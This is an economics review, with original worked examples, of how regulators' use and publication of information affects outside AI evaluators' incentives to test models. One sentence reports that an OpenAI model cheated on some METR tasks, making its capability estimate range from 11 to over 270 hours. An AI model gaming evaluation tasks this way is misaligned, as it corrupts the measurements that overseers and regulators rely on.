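Earlier theories of public information mostly concern large groups whose members care about each other's choices. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) analyses a "beauty contest", named after Keynes's comparison of investors with people guessing which faces others will find prettiest. Each person wants their action to be close to the true state (with weight 1 − r) and to everyone else's actions (with weight r). Each has a private signal of precision k, and everyone sees a public signal of precision t.

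Someone who cared only about the state would give the private signal a weight of k/(t + k). In the beauty contest, the weight is

(1 − r)k/(t + (1 − r)k).

If t = k = 1 and r = 0.5, the weight on the private signal is a third instead of a half. People rely more on the public signal because they know that others have seen it too, so its errors affect everyone at once. More public information can then move people's actions further from the truth. With r = 0.75 and k = 8, the average squared distance between actions and the state is 0.125 without a public signal and 0.167 with one of precision 1. It returns to 0.125 only when the public signal's precision reaches 4.

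Morris and Shin assume that people get their private signals for free. They remark at the end that people would have less incentive to acquire signals if they were costly. In *Knowing What Others Know*, Hellwig and Veldkamp (2008) let people buy information in a similar game and find that those who want to act alike also want to know what others know. A signal is worth more to a buyer the more others have bought, even if the signals are private and have independent errors.

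Their result for people who want to act differently from others is closer to Nieto-Barthaburu's. When r is −1, each person's ideal action is twice the state, minus the average action. If nobody else knows anything, the average doesn't move with the state, and the ideal action changes by two points for each point of the state. If everyone else knows the state, the average moves with it, so the ideal action changes by only one point and the loss from misjudging the state is a quarter as large. Other people's informed actions offset the state much as a regulator's would, although nobody intends this.

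Colombo, Femminis and Pavan (2014), in *Information Acquisition and Welfare*, treat a wider class of games in which people choose the precision of their private signals. Szkup (2012), in *Information Acquisition and Welfare*, a set of slides discussing the work before its publication, gives a formula for the precision they choose. Applied to the beauty contest with a constant price of data, it becomes

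k = 1/√c − t/(1 − r).

Each unit of public precision displaces one unit of private precision if people don't want to match each other (r = 0), and two units if r = 0.5. Wanting to match therefore makes crowding out worse, but crowding out happens even without it. Colombo and colleagues also show that Morris and Shin's warning about public information applies less widely once people choose how much to learn, partly because they save money on research.

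None of these three models has a policymaker who changes the outcome. In Morris and Shin's model, nature fixes the state, and the authorities decide only how much to reveal about it. Public information can therefore replace private information or give people something to coordinate on. But it cannot make a regulator act less on her own signal, or expose a hidden corrective action, because these models have no regulator who intervenes.

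### Models with an active policymaker

*Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information* (James and Lawler, 2011) extends Morris and Shin's model by letting the central bank use a policy instrument as well as make announcements. James and Lawler conclude that the bank should never disclose its information. This conclusion is about welfare, not how much research people do.

Kohlhas (2017), in *An Informational Rationale for Action over Disclosure*, studies a problem closer to the forecaster's. People try to predict the state minus the policymaker's response, and they don't care about matching each other. They learn from the average of everyone's actions, which reveals more if each person relies on private information. Kohlhas argues that a policymaker can reduce people's uncertainty either by publishing her information or by acting on it, and that both lead people to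 rely less on their own signals. He concludes that she should act on her information without publishing it, because she can adjust how strongly she acts but can withhold part of what she knows only by adding noise to what she publishes.

This appears to conflict with Nieto-Barthaburu's finding that publication can encourage research. But Kohlhas notes in passing that disclosure can have the opposite effect on private information if the policymaker acts strongly enough. Suppose the policymaker's signal is as precise as each person's own, and people learn nothing from the average action. If she offsets 80% of what her signal shows and keeps it secret, people give their own signals a weight of 0.2. Publishing it raises that weight to 0.5. If she offsets only 20%, publishing lowers the weight from 0.8 to 0.5. Kohlhas sets aside the case of strong action because a policymaker who chose her policy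 to maximise welfare would never act so forcefully while keeping her signal secret. A real regulator might, for instance if the law told her to remove as much danger as she could.

People in Kohlhas's model also receive their signals without effort or expense, and conclusions about policy can change when signals require either. Paciello and Wiederholt find that a central bank should never completely offset a markup shock if firms' attention to the shock is fixed, but should always do so if firms choose how much attention to give it. *Investment Subsidies with Spillovers and Endogenous Private Information* (Colombo, Femminis and Pavan, 2025) studies a government that wants firms to learn more before they invest, for example in AI. It shows that a suitably designed subsidy can lead firms both to gather information and to use it in society's interest, even though the government cannot verify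 either.

### A government institute with test results to publish

Suppose a government institute tests new AI models, passes the results to a regulator, and either publishes them or keeps them secret. How this choice affects an outside evaluator depends on the evaluator's goal, as the following figures show for t = h = 1 and c = 0.04.

| What the evaluator wants | k if the tests are secret | k if they are published |
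|---|---|---|
| To predict the outcome under a strong regulator (μ = 1) | 1.5 | 3 |
| To predict the outcome under a weak regulator (μ = 0.2) | 3.5 | 3 |
| To be right about the state | 4 | 3 |
| To be right about the state and, with equal weight, to agree with other evaluators | 3 | 1 |

Publication helps only in the first row. If an evaluator in that row cannot see the institute's results, he assumes that the regulator already knows about much of what he could find and will deal with it. When the results are published, he can see what the institute missed. In the third row, the regulator's action is irrelevant, so the published tests only give him data that he doesn't have to collect himself.

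The last row matters if evaluators are afraid of being alone in calling a model dangerous or safe. When the government publishes a verdict, they can agree with it, and they do much less work of their own.

An institute may have good reason for secrecy, since detailed results on biological weapons could help someone build one. For the evaluator in the first row, announcing the regulator's decision before he made his forecast would be enough. He would then have to predict only the state. If he knew how strongly she responds to evidence, he could work out her test result from the decision and would buy 3 units, as he would under full publication. If he didn't know, he would learn less about the state from the decision and would buy at least 3 units.

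## What changes when the regulator acts on the evaluator's finding

So far the regulator has acted only on her own information, regardless of what the forecaster discovered. But she may act on an AI evaluator's findings. If a test shows that a model can guide a novice through making a virus, for example, she may delay the model's release. The evaluator's research then changes the outcome as well as his prediction of it.

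Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu study part of this problem. Their policymaker knows only what she can infer about the state from the forecast, so her policy depends on it. But their forecaster gets his information for free, so they can show how he would use it but not how much he would acquire.

### Why the best forecast is shaded

The regulator again offsets a share x of the danger she infers, and the forecaster knows only the mean μ and variance σ² of x. Suppose her target is zero, μ = 0.5, σ² = 0.16, and the forecaster knows that the state is 1. If the regulator also learns the state, she will offset half of it on average, so the expected outcome is 0.5. But the forecaster's best forecast is 0.3. More generally, when the state is θ, he forecasts 0.3θ although the expected outcome is 0.5θ.

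The evaluator forecasts low because the regulator uses his forecast to decide how strongly to act. She expects him to report 0.3θ, where θ is the state, so she takes a forecast of 0.3 to mean the state is 1 and a forecast of 0.6 to mean it is 2. A higher forecast leads her to act more strongly, and because he doesn't know x, stronger action makes the outcome harder for him to predict. The table shows his options when the state is 1, ignoring chance.

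| Forecast | State she infers | Expected outcome | Squared bias | Variance from her response | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.375 | 1.25 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

A forecast of 0.5 would be a bad mistake, because the regulator would infer a state of 1.67 and do far too much. A forecast of 0.375 would be right on average, but only because it would exaggerate the danger and provoke a stronger response. The evaluator does best to accept some bias in his forecast to make the regulator's response more predictable.

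The regulator isn't deceived, since she knows how much the evaluator shades his forecast and can work out the state exactly. But shading leaves him worse off than if he could commit to forecasting 0.5θ. She would then read 0.5 as a state of 1, and his expected squared error would fall from 0.20 to 0.16. Once she trusted that rule, though, he would gain by forecasting 0.43 instead of 0.5, so she has no reason to trust it unless something holds him to it.

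If the regulator is too unpredictable, no stable amount of shading exists. Suppose she expects him to report cθ. His best reply is to report

cθ · (μ + c)/[σ² + (μ + c)²].

The fraction that multiplies cθ can never exceed 1/(2σ). When σ² is greater than 1/4, this limit is below 1, so he always shades his forecast more than she expects, and if she allows for that, he shades it further still. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu therefore conclude that no linear equilibrium exists, meaning none in which his forecast is a fixed multiple of the state plus a constant.

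This breakdown can happen only if the regulator might overreact, offsetting more than all of the danger. If the fraction offset always lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most 1/4, which is too little. If the regulator is equally likely to offset a tenth of the danger or 1.3 times the danger, the variance is 0.36, which is enough.

Feedback also makes a forecaster's track record misleading. If μ is 1, the regulator brings the outcome back to her target on average, whatever the state was. Past forecasts would then show no relation to past outcomes, even though the regulator had learned the state exactly from each forecast. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu report a similar pattern in the Federal Reserve staff's inflation forecasts. In ten-year windows ending between the mid-1980s and early 1990s, inflation rose by about one point for each extra point that the staff forecast. The relation turned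 negative in windows ending in the mid-2000s and later vanished. Feedback is one of several possible causes they suggest. Likewise, an AI evaluator whose warnings led to prompt repairs would seem worthless to anyone who judged him by how often the predicted harm occurred.

### When no forecast can be right

Grunberg and Modigliani's proof that a published forecast can come true assumes that the response to the forecast has no sudden jumps. A regulator who acts only above some threshold violates that assumption.

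*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Officials impose social distancing if a forecaster puts the probability of a large outbreak above one half, and in this simplified example distancing always works. If the forecaster says 90%, officials act and there is no outbreak, but if the forecaster says 10%, they do nothing and there is one. Any other forecast fails in one of these two ways.

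The forecaster can avoid this problem by making a *conditional* forecast, which gives one prediction for each thing officials might do. He predicts an outbreak without distancing and none with it, and both predictions are correct whatever officials decide. An AI evaluator can do the same by reporting what a model would enable with its present safeguards and with better ones. The prediction for present safeguards is a forecast of the state θ.

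Paying an evaluator for accuracy is still difficult. The usual scoring rules reward honest forecasts of events the forecaster can't affect, but Boeken and colleagues prove that these rules generally fail when he can affect them, even if his forecasts are conditional. He can gain by steering officials towards whichever action has the most predictable result. For example, he might favor a ban because it is easy to predict that a banned model will do no harm.

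Monetary economists met a related problem when they considered having central banks set interest rates based on private forecasts. Suppose a central bank adjusts rates until professional forecasters predict exactly 2% inflation. If it succeeds, the forecast is 2% whether inflationary pressure is strong or weak, so the bank can no longer tell from the forecast which way to move rates. Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, show that such strict targeting is typically inconsistent with a rational-expectations equilibrium, in which people forecast correctly given what they know. They accept that private forecasts may contain useful information, but conclude that a central bank must ultimately rely on its own model of the economy.

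### Prices as a guide to intervention

Regulators and company boards also look to market prices for information, and prices have the same weakness as forecasts. Suppose a company would be worth 60 under its present chief executive and 80 if the board replaced him. A second company is worth 80 under its present chief executive, whom the board would keep. If investors expect each board to make the right decision, both companies trade at 80, and neither board can tell from the price alone whether it should replace its chief executive.

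In *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2009) find that the solution to this kind of problem depends on what the decision-maker already knows. In the example, a board whose own estimate of the company's value is always off by less than 10 can tell a 60 from an 80, so it can work out the value from the price. A board with moderately good information of its own may misread the market and intervene too often or too rarely. A board with poor information can't learn what it needs from the price, even if investors know everything. A regulator who cuts her own staff because outsiders supply the information may then be unable to interpret it.

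Reliance on prices can also change how traders behave. In Bond and Goldstein's working paper, mild corrective action protects traders from risk when it rests on information that the share price doesn't contain. If the government relies more heavily on the price, traders lose some of that protection and trade more cautiously, so the price reveals less. The government would therefore do better to commit to making less than full use of the price. An official who overrated her own information would underuse the price even without a formal commitment. The published 2015 version, which uses a different model, also finds that limited reliance on prices is sometimes best.

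Boleslavsky, Kelly and Taylor (2017) describe an authority that watches trading for signs of trouble before deciding whether to intervene. Intervention weakens the link between the initial state and the asset's final payoff, so investors who know of a problem are reluctant to make the large trades that would reveal it. In *Market-Based Mechanisms*, Valenzuela-Stookey and Poggi (2021) study more generally what a decision-maker can achieve by tying her actions to market outcomes when she worries about manipulation or about the market settling in more than one way.

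Unlike these traders, an evaluator doesn't need to hide what he knows to profit from it, so he can hand over his results. The important question is then how much he would spend to get them.

### An evaluator whose results the regulator uses

Neither forecasting paper covers an evaluator who buys information that the regulator then acts on. The calculation below, which is original to this report, adds that case to Nieto-Barthaburu's model.

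The evaluator chooses a precision k, runs his test and honestly reports the result to the regulator, who knows how precise it is. He then predicts the outcome without seeing the regulator's own signal. As before, he wants to minimise his squared error plus the cost of the test. The regulator combines his result with public information and her signal, and offsets a share x of her estimate.

Let m be her estimate of the state after she has combined everything. The outcome is then

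y = (θ − m) + (1 − x)m + ε.

The first part is danger that neither of them has detected. Its variance is 1/(t + h + k), because they have pooled all their information. The second part is the danger she knows about and leaves in place. He can't predict this part perfectly, because m depends partly on her signal. From his point of view, m has a variance of

1/(t + k) − 1/(t + h + k),

which is the amount by which her signal would improve his own estimate. He also doesn't know x. That adds σ² times the average square of m, which is 1/t − 1/(t + h + k). Putting these together, his expected squared error is

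(1 − μ)²/(t + k) + (2μ − μ² − σ²)/(t + h + k) + σ²/t + var(ε),

and the marginal benefit of precision is

(1 − μ)²/(t + k)² + (2μ − μ² − σ²)/(t + h + k)².

If he can predict x exactly, σ² is zero and the numerators (1 − μ)² and 2μ − μ² add up to 1. The marginal benefit of precision is then a weighted average of its value without a regulator, 1/(t + k)², and its value to someone who already has the regulator's signal, 1/(t + h + k)². A stronger regulator moves the average towards the second value until μ reaches 1.

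The table compares the evaluator's purchases with those in the original model, for t = h = 1, σ² = 0 and c = 0.04. Without a regulator, he would buy 4 units.

| Mean strength (μ) | k if she ignores his result | k if she uses it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 3.70 |
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 3.31 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 |

At μ = 1, the evaluator does twice as much research if the regulator uses his result as he does if she ignores it. The extra research doesn't improve his prediction, which is zero whatever he finds because he expects her to offset all the danger she knows about. It helps him by making her action more accurate, which brings the outcome closer to zero. With k = 3, she gives his result three-fifths of the weight in her estimate. If it is one point too high, she offsets 0.6 points too much and the outcome misses his prediction by 0.6 points, whereas his errors affect only his prediction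 when she ignores his result.

The regulator still crowds out some of the evaluator's investment, since he buys 3 units instead of 4, but the effect is much milder. Because the marginal benefit can't fall below 1/(t + h + k)², each unit of precision that the regulator has displaces at most one unit of his. At μ = 1 the public, the regulator and the evaluator together have 5 units, the same total as the public and the evaluator would have without her. When she ignored his work, the total was 3.5, and she could use only 2 of those units. As long as her response is predictable and the price of data is constant, a regulator who uses the evaluator's result never makes the total smaller than it would be without her.

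The evaluator still buys less information when the regulator knows more. At μ = 1, he buys 1 unit if h rises from 1 to 3, and none if h reaches 4. But he now holds back because she already has the information, so buying less is a reasonable way to save money.

The evaluator doesn't always do more research when the regulator uses his result. If data costs 0.5 per unit and μ is 0.2, he buys 0.22 units when she uses it and 0.27 when she ignores it. The difference is small and arises only when he would buy very little anyway, but it means a promise to read evaluators' reports won't necessarily lead to more testing.

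Bond and Goldstein's traders react in the opposite way to the evaluator when the government relies on them, because they can respond to the extra risk by buying fewer shares. The evaluator can't scale back his prediction, so he can only reduce his risk by getting better information.

### A regulator with no information of her own

An AI regulator might know nothing about a new model except what the public knows and what evaluators report to her. With h = 0, the two denominators in the marginal benefit are equal, and it becomes

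(1 − σ²)/(t + k)².

The amount of information the evaluator buys no longer depends on the regulator's average strength μ. If her response is predictable, he buys 4 units, as he would without her, whether she offsets a tenth of the danger or all of it. As in the case where she published her signal, he knows everything she will act on, so he can't count on her to correct dangers he has missed.

Siemroth (2018), in *The informational content of prices when policy makers react to financial markets*, finds a close parallel in asset markets. A policymaker's goals affect how much prices reveal if she has private information, but not if she learns only from prices and an equilibrium exists. In both settings, intervention affects the information others supply only when the policymaker knows something they don't.

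Crowding out returns when the regulator's response is unpredictable. At σ² = 0.16, research is worth 84% as much as without a regulator, and the evaluator acquires 3.58 units. At σ² = 0.25, he acquires 3.33. Uncertainty about x had no such effect in the original model, because the regulator's action never depended on his research. Here, if the test is worthless, her estimate stays at zero and she does nothing, so he doesn't need to know x. But a good test will often lead her to conclude that the AI model is much more or less dangerous than expected, and he then has to guess how far she will go.

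These figures assume that he gives her the test result itself. If she sees only his forecast, he will shade it as Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu describe, and the shading makes his information less valuable to him. Combining the two models, the factor 1 − σ² becomes

[1 + √(1 − 4σ²)]/2.

At σ² = 0.16, this is 0.8 instead of 0.84, and the evaluator acquires 3.47 units. At σ² = 0.25, the largest value for which a linear equilibrium exists, it is 0.5 instead of 0.75, and he acquires 2.54 units instead of 3.33. So a regulator who is hard to predict has a reason to ask evaluators for their data as well as their verdicts. She could infer their information from a shaded forecast, but they would have gathered less.

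The regulator could also become easier to predict. At σ² = 0.16, the evaluator spends 0.143 on testing the model and would pay almost as much, up to 0.127, to learn the regulator's intentions, x, before making his prediction. In the Chinese market that Brunnermeier and colleagues describe, each investor can study the asset or the government but not both, so the two kinds of research compete. An evaluator who can afford both buys more information about the model once he knows x, 4 units instead of 3.58. If his staff have time for only one, he must choose between them, as the investors do.

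### A yes-or-no decision

The regulator in these models responds more to stronger evidence, but a decision to block a release is all or nothing. The following example, also original to this reference, therefore replaces the gradual response with a trigger.

Suppose that one new model in ten is dangerous and that the regulator blocks a model if she thinks the probability of danger is above 25%. An evaluator's test flags 90% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the test flags 90 of the 100 dangerous models and 180 of the 900 safe ones. A flagged model has a 90 in 270 chance of being dangerous, or 33%, so the regulator blocks it. A model that passes has about a 1.4% chance of being dangerous, so she lets it through.

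If the regulator has no other evidence, she would allow every model without the evaluator's result, since 10% is below her threshold. The result changes her decision in 270 of 1,000 cases.

Now suppose the regulator has already run an equally good test of her own, whose errors are independent of the evaluator's. Her test raises an alarm in 270 of 1,000 cases. In 153 of those, his test finds nothing, which lowers the probability of danger to 5.9%, so she lifts the block. The probability is also 5.9% when her test finds nothing and his raises an alarm, so she still does nothing. His result therefore changes her decision in 15.3% of all cases, always by overturning an alarm.

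Her test has made his more useful by her own standards. Her threshold of 25% means she considers allowing a dangerous model three times as bad as blocking a safe one. If each safe model blocked counts as a loss of 1 and each dangerous model allowed counts as a loss of 3, her losses per 1,000 models are as follows.

| Tests available | Dangerous models allowed | Safe models blocked | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
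| None | 100 | 0 | 300 |
| One | 10 | 180 | 210 |
| Two | 19 | 36 | 93 |

The first test reduces the regulator's loss by 90 and the second by 117. A single test with many false alarms leads her to block many safe models, and the second test clears most of them. How often a finding changes a decision is therefore a poor measure of its value.

The evaluator still wants to predict the outcome, so his interests may be quite different. Let the outcome be 1 if a dangerous model causes harm and 0 otherwise, and suppose that blocking a model prevents all harm. He predicts the probability of harm after seeing his own result but not the regulator's.

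| Regulator | His expected squared error without his test | With his test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0900 | 0.0699 |
| Acts only on his test | 0.0900 | 0.0099 |
| Has her own test and ignores his | 0.0099 | 0.0097 |
| Has her own test and uses both | 0.0099 | 0.0186 |

The third row is an extreme case of Nieto-Barthaburu's result. The regulator's test misses one dangerous model in ten, so only a tenth of the original danger remains, and the evaluator's gain from testing is a hundredth of what it would be without the regulator.

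In the second row, where the regulator relies on the evaluator's finding, he gains four times as much from testing as he would without a regulator. If he flags a model, she blocks it and it does no harm, so he can predict its outcome with certainty. Regulation therefore strongly crowds in his testing, even though he cares only about accuracy.

The last row is more troubling because the regulator gains most from a second test there, but the test nearly doubles the evaluator's error. When the evaluator's test overturns the regulator's alarms, models she would have blocked reach the market, and a few are dangerous. His test raises the number of harmful cases from 10 to 19 in 1,000. He would predict outcomes better if he left her alarms alone, and he would rather not test at all if he had to share whatever he found. An evaluator who cared about safety might also hesitate to test, but because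 of the harm rather than his prediction error.

With this test, an alarm can persuade the regulator to block a model only if she already put the probability of danger above about 7%. Below that, she allows the model whatever the evaluator finds, and he gains as much from testing as he would without her. Above 25%, she would block the model without his help, so no harm could occur and an evaluator interested only in accuracy would have nothing to learn.

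Dow, Goldstein and Guembel (2013), in *Incentives for information production in markets where prices affect real investment*, describe an equivalent problem for stock traders who pay for information about a project that a company may not undertake. The less likely the company is to go ahead, the more likely their information is to have no value for trading. They show that a small decline in a company's prospects can then lead to a market breakdown. AI evaluators paid for accurate predictions would likewise neglect the models that everyone expected the regulator to block.

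A regulator with her own test may also change which tests are worth buying. To reverse one of her clearances, an evaluator would need a test that flagged 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flagged fewer than 3.75% of safe ones, whereas the test in the example wrongly flags 20%. If his test made the same mistakes as hers, it would never change her mind. An evaluator who hopes to find dangers she missed should therefore spend his money on different methods and fewer false alarms, even if that means testing fewer models.

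## What an evaluator is trying to achieve: accuracy, safety or influence

An evaluator who cares only about predicting outcomes may refuse to run a test that the regulator badly needs. Most evaluators probably have other aims, such as measuring a model correctly, preventing harm, or getting governments to listen to them and hire them again. The same regulator can discourage an evaluator with one of these aims from testing and encourage an evaluator with another.

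Nieto-Barthaburu's result doesn't apply to an evaluator who measures a model, because later policy doesn't change what they measured. It also doesn't apply to an evaluator who prevents harm by informing the regulator, because their findings change the regulator's policy.

The table shows how much precision each evaluator acquires, with t = h = 1, c = 0.04 and a regulator whose response is predictable (σ² = 0). The forecaster's figures follow from Nieto-Barthaburu's formula. The other two columns and the worked examples in the rest of this section are original to this report.

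| Mean strength (μ) | To predict the outcome, if the regulator ignores his finding | To measure the model | To reduce harm through the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 |

As the regulator goes from doing nothing to offsetting all the danger she expects, the forecaster cuts his research by more than half. The evaluator who measures the model does as much research as before, and the one who wants to reduce harm starts testing.

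### Measuring the model

For an evaluator who wants to be right about the state θ, the marginal benefit of precision is 1/(t + k)², however strong the regulator is.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* contains measurements of this kind. A time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts that an AI agent will succeed half the time. METR hires skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, runs the agent six times on each task, and fits a curve relating the agent's success to task length. For OpenAI's GPT-5, the estimate was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The accuracy of that estimate doesn't depend on whether a regulator restricts GPT-5.

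The regulator can displace this evaluator's effort only by publishing her own test results, which replace his one for one, as Ui describes. The difficulty of measuring precisely may matter more to him. METR warned in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that agents could already do nearly all of its tasks, so measuring stronger agents would require longer tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take a human 16 hours or more. In June 2026 METR could not settle on a figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, because the model cheated on some tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

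If the price of a unit of precision rose from 0.04 to 0.16, this evaluator would cut his purchase from 4 units to 1.5. The forecaster makes the same cut when he faces a regulator with μ = 1. A fall in testing after a new law would therefore be weak evidence of crowding out unless the cost of testing had stayed about the same.

The evaluator might also care less about models that nobody will use. METR publishes time horizons only for models that are already public, and it prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI, although it runs some out of curiosity. Suppose an evaluator sees no value in measuring a model that is never released, and thinks there is a 36% chance that the regulator will block the model on other grounds. The marginal benefit of precision then falls by 36%, and the evaluator buys 3 units of precision instead of 4.

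### Reducing harm through the regulator

Suppose the evaluator reports his result honestly and wants the outcome y to equal the regulator's target of zero. His loss is y², so he dislikes needless restrictions as well as danger.

As before, the danger that nobody detected has a variance of 1/(t + h + k). The danger she knows about has a variance of 1/t − 1/(t + h + k), and on average she leaves a share of (1 − μ)² + σ² of this variance in place. Adding the two parts and chance gives an expected loss of

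(2μ − μ² − σ²)/(t + h + k) + [(1 − μ)² + σ²]/t + var(ε),

and the marginal benefit of precision is

(2μ − μ² − σ²)/(t + h + k)².

If μ and σ² are zero, the evaluator buys nothing, because knowledge that nobody acts on prevents no harm. He starts to buy when μ passes about 0.08 and buys most when μ reaches 1. Above 1 she overreacts, and he buys less, with 2 units at μ = 1.6 and none at μ = 2. He also buys less when she is unpredictable. At μ = 0.4, he buys 1.5 units instead of 2 if σ² is 0.16.

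An evaluator who wants to predict the outcome also buys 3 units at μ = 1 when the regulator uses his finding. Without the regulator, he would buy 4, while the evaluator who wants to reduce harm would buy none.

A better-informed regulator still crowds out testing. At μ = 1, the evaluator buys 3 units if the regulator's precision h is 1, 1 unit if h is 3, and none if h is 4. The regulator's strength and knowledge therefore have opposite effects on testing, whereas in Nieto-Barthaburu's model both usually discourage research. A reform that gave a weak regulator new powers and a large testing staff might leave an evaluator's work unchanged. If μ rose from 0.2 to 1 while h rose from 1 to 3, the evaluator would buy 1 unit both before and after the reform.

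Developers can act on findings too. If a developer with the same information as the regulator would offset 40% of the known danger by itself, the evaluator would buy 2 units even without a regulator. A regulator who offset the remaining 60% would raise the purchase to 3 units, a smaller increase than the rise from 0 to 3 in the table.

All of this assumes that the regulator can tell how good the test was. Suppose instead that she can only guess its precision and gives the result the weight that her guess deserves. If the evaluator does more careful work, his errors shrink, but she doesn't rely on him any more than before. The marginal benefit of precision, when her guess is right, becomes

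(μ² + σ²)/(t + h + k)².

At μ = 0.6, he now buys 1 unit instead of 2.6, and at μ = 0.4 he buys none. At μ = 1 he may still buy 3, but only if she expects him to, because he has no reason to do better if she expects shoddy work and ignores the result.

She can motivate him by overreacting to what he finds. At μ = 1.5 he could buy up to 5.5 units, although her response would then be too strong. *Motivating Agents to Acquire Information* reaches a similar conclusion for two advisers who want to influence a decision, when the decision-maker can't pay them and isn't sure how accurate they are. The best rule in that setting makes the decision extremely sensitive to their combined information.

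An evaluator who cares about danger but not about needless restrictions would gain nothing from testing under the symmetrical policy rule. Better information leads the regulator to restrict dangerous models more and safe models less, so the average danger stays the same. The evaluator does gain if the regulator acts only when a model seems more dangerous than expected. If the regulator offsets all of that excess, raising the total precision from 2 to 5 moves the average danger from 0.28 to 0.36 points below the expected level.

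The same disagreement can arise when the regulator either blocks or allows a model. In the earlier example, a second test led her to block 144 fewer safe models per 1,000 but to allow 9 additional dangerous ones. This made her much better off, but an evaluator who considered a dangerous release more than 16 times as bad as a blocked safe model would prefer not to run the test.

### When a regulator can overrule the evaluator

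Some evaluators want a regulator to adopt the remedy they favour, whether or not it's the best one for her. Aghion and Tirole (1997) study a subordinate with this motive in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. He looks for a good project to recommend to his superior, who has the formal right to decide. If she has learned enough to judge the projects herself, she picks the one she likes best. If she hasn't, she approves his recommendation because it is likely to be better than one she picked blindly, and he then has what Aghion and Tirole call real authority.

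Let E be the probability that the superior informs herself, e the probability that the subordinate does, and b his benefit when she adopts his favourite project. His research makes a difference only if she is uninformed, so he increases his effort until

(1 − E)b = the marginal cost of e.

If b is 1 and research costs the agent e², he chooses e = 0.5 when the principal never informs herself and e = 0.25 when she informs herself half the time. A regulator with a large testing staff would reduce an evaluator's initiative in the same way.

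An evaluator who wants to reduce harm also investigates less when the regulator knows more, but he is glad to help her learn. The subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model may not want to help his superior learn. He withholds a lead that would make her investigation easier when he is more likely to get the outcome he prefers through his own discoveries than through her choice. An evaluator who favours a particular remedy might likewise send a regulator his conclusions but withhold the methods she would need to check them.

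Several conditions can protect a subordinate's initiative by making the superior less likely to overrule him. An overloaded superior has too little time to look into each proposal. Aghion and Tirole show that a firm benefits from giving her more subordinates than she can properly supervise, because they then expect her to accept their advice most of the time. She also investigates less when a decision is urgent. Even a superior with time to spare can build a reputation for overruling people only on important matters. By this reasoning, a small agency that had to rule on many models before their release dates would give evaluators a strong motive to investigate, though it would also approve some bad recommendations.

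Checking an evaluator's diligence is different from repeating his investigation. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with cases such as tax evasion, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrongdoing and closer monitoring improves behaviour. A regulator who checked whether an auditor had run a required list of tests would probably get more work out of him, but she might get less if she ran her own search for unknown dangers.

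### Rewards that depend on the decision

A regulator often can't verify how hard an evaluator searched, but everyone can see what the regulator decided. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) therefore considers agents whose rewards depend on the decision. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) explains the problem with asking one such agent to look for arguments on both sides. Opposing evidence cancels out, so an agent who finds both arguments gets the same decision, and the same reward, as if he had found neither.

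Suppose an evaluator receives 100 whenever the regulator changes the rules, in either direction. Searching for evidence on one side costs 10 and succeeds 40% of the time. If he finds evidence that a model is dangerous, he can stop and collect 100. Searching for evidence of safety as well would reduce his expected payoff to 50, because it would cost another 10 and might cancel his first finding. He therefore stops, and the regulator sees only the evidence of danger.

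Dewatripont and Tirole's solution is to hire two advocates. In the version that Beniers and colleagues analyse, one searches first and the other follows. The first advocate receives about 42 if the rules tighten. This happens 24% of the time, so on average the payment just covers the search cost of 10. If the first advocate finds evidence of danger, the second receives 25 for finding evidence of safety that restores the status quo, which again just covers the cost on average. Beniers and colleagues compare this with European budgets, where spending ministries argue for more money before the finance ministry looks for cuts. Taking turns is slower, but if both advocates search at once, the decision-maker has to pay them more because one may give up as soon as the other succeeds.

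AI evaluators might receive attention or further contracts instead of a bonus, but the reasoning is similar. An evaluator who gains prestige each time a regulator acts on his warnings will look for danger and neglect evidence of safety. The evaluator has more to gain from searching if the regulator has the power to act, and nothing to gain if the regulator already has enough evidence and is about to act. The evaluator's bias is tolerable if someone else looks for evidence of safety, which developers have every reason to do. Using biased evaluators may also save money, since *Partisan Advocates* finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones.

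Beniers and colleagues assume that agents can neither forge nor conceal evidence. This assumption is optimistic when the agent is a developer that controls access to its own model.

### Disagreement as a motive

In Aghion and Tirole's account, an adviser works harder when the decision-maker is less likely to overrule him. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) shows that he may also work harder because the decision-maker disagrees with him. In this model, both want the decision to match the true state, but they start with different opinions about what that state is likely to be. The adviser thinks the evidence will probably prove him right, so he has a reason to look for it.

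Suppose a regulator sets safeguards equal to her estimate of a model's danger, which starts at 0 with a variance of 1. An evaluator's estimate starts at 1, also with a variance of 1. Without a test, he expects a squared gap between danger and safeguards of 2, of which 1 comes from uncertainty and 1 from what he sees as her mistake. A public test with a precision of 1 halves both the uncertainty and the disagreement, which reduces the expected squared gap to 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. The test is therefore worth 1.25 to him, compared with 0.5 if they had agreed at the start.

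A simple preference for strict regulation doesn't have this effect. Che and Kartik's formula gives these values for the same test.

| The evaluator's view, compared with the regulator's | Value of the test to him |
|---|---|
| Expects the same danger and wants the same safeguards for it | 0.5 |
| Expects the same danger but wants safeguards one point stricter | 0.5 |
| Expects one more point of danger | 1.25 |
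| Expects one more point of danger and wants safeguards one point stricter | 2.25 |
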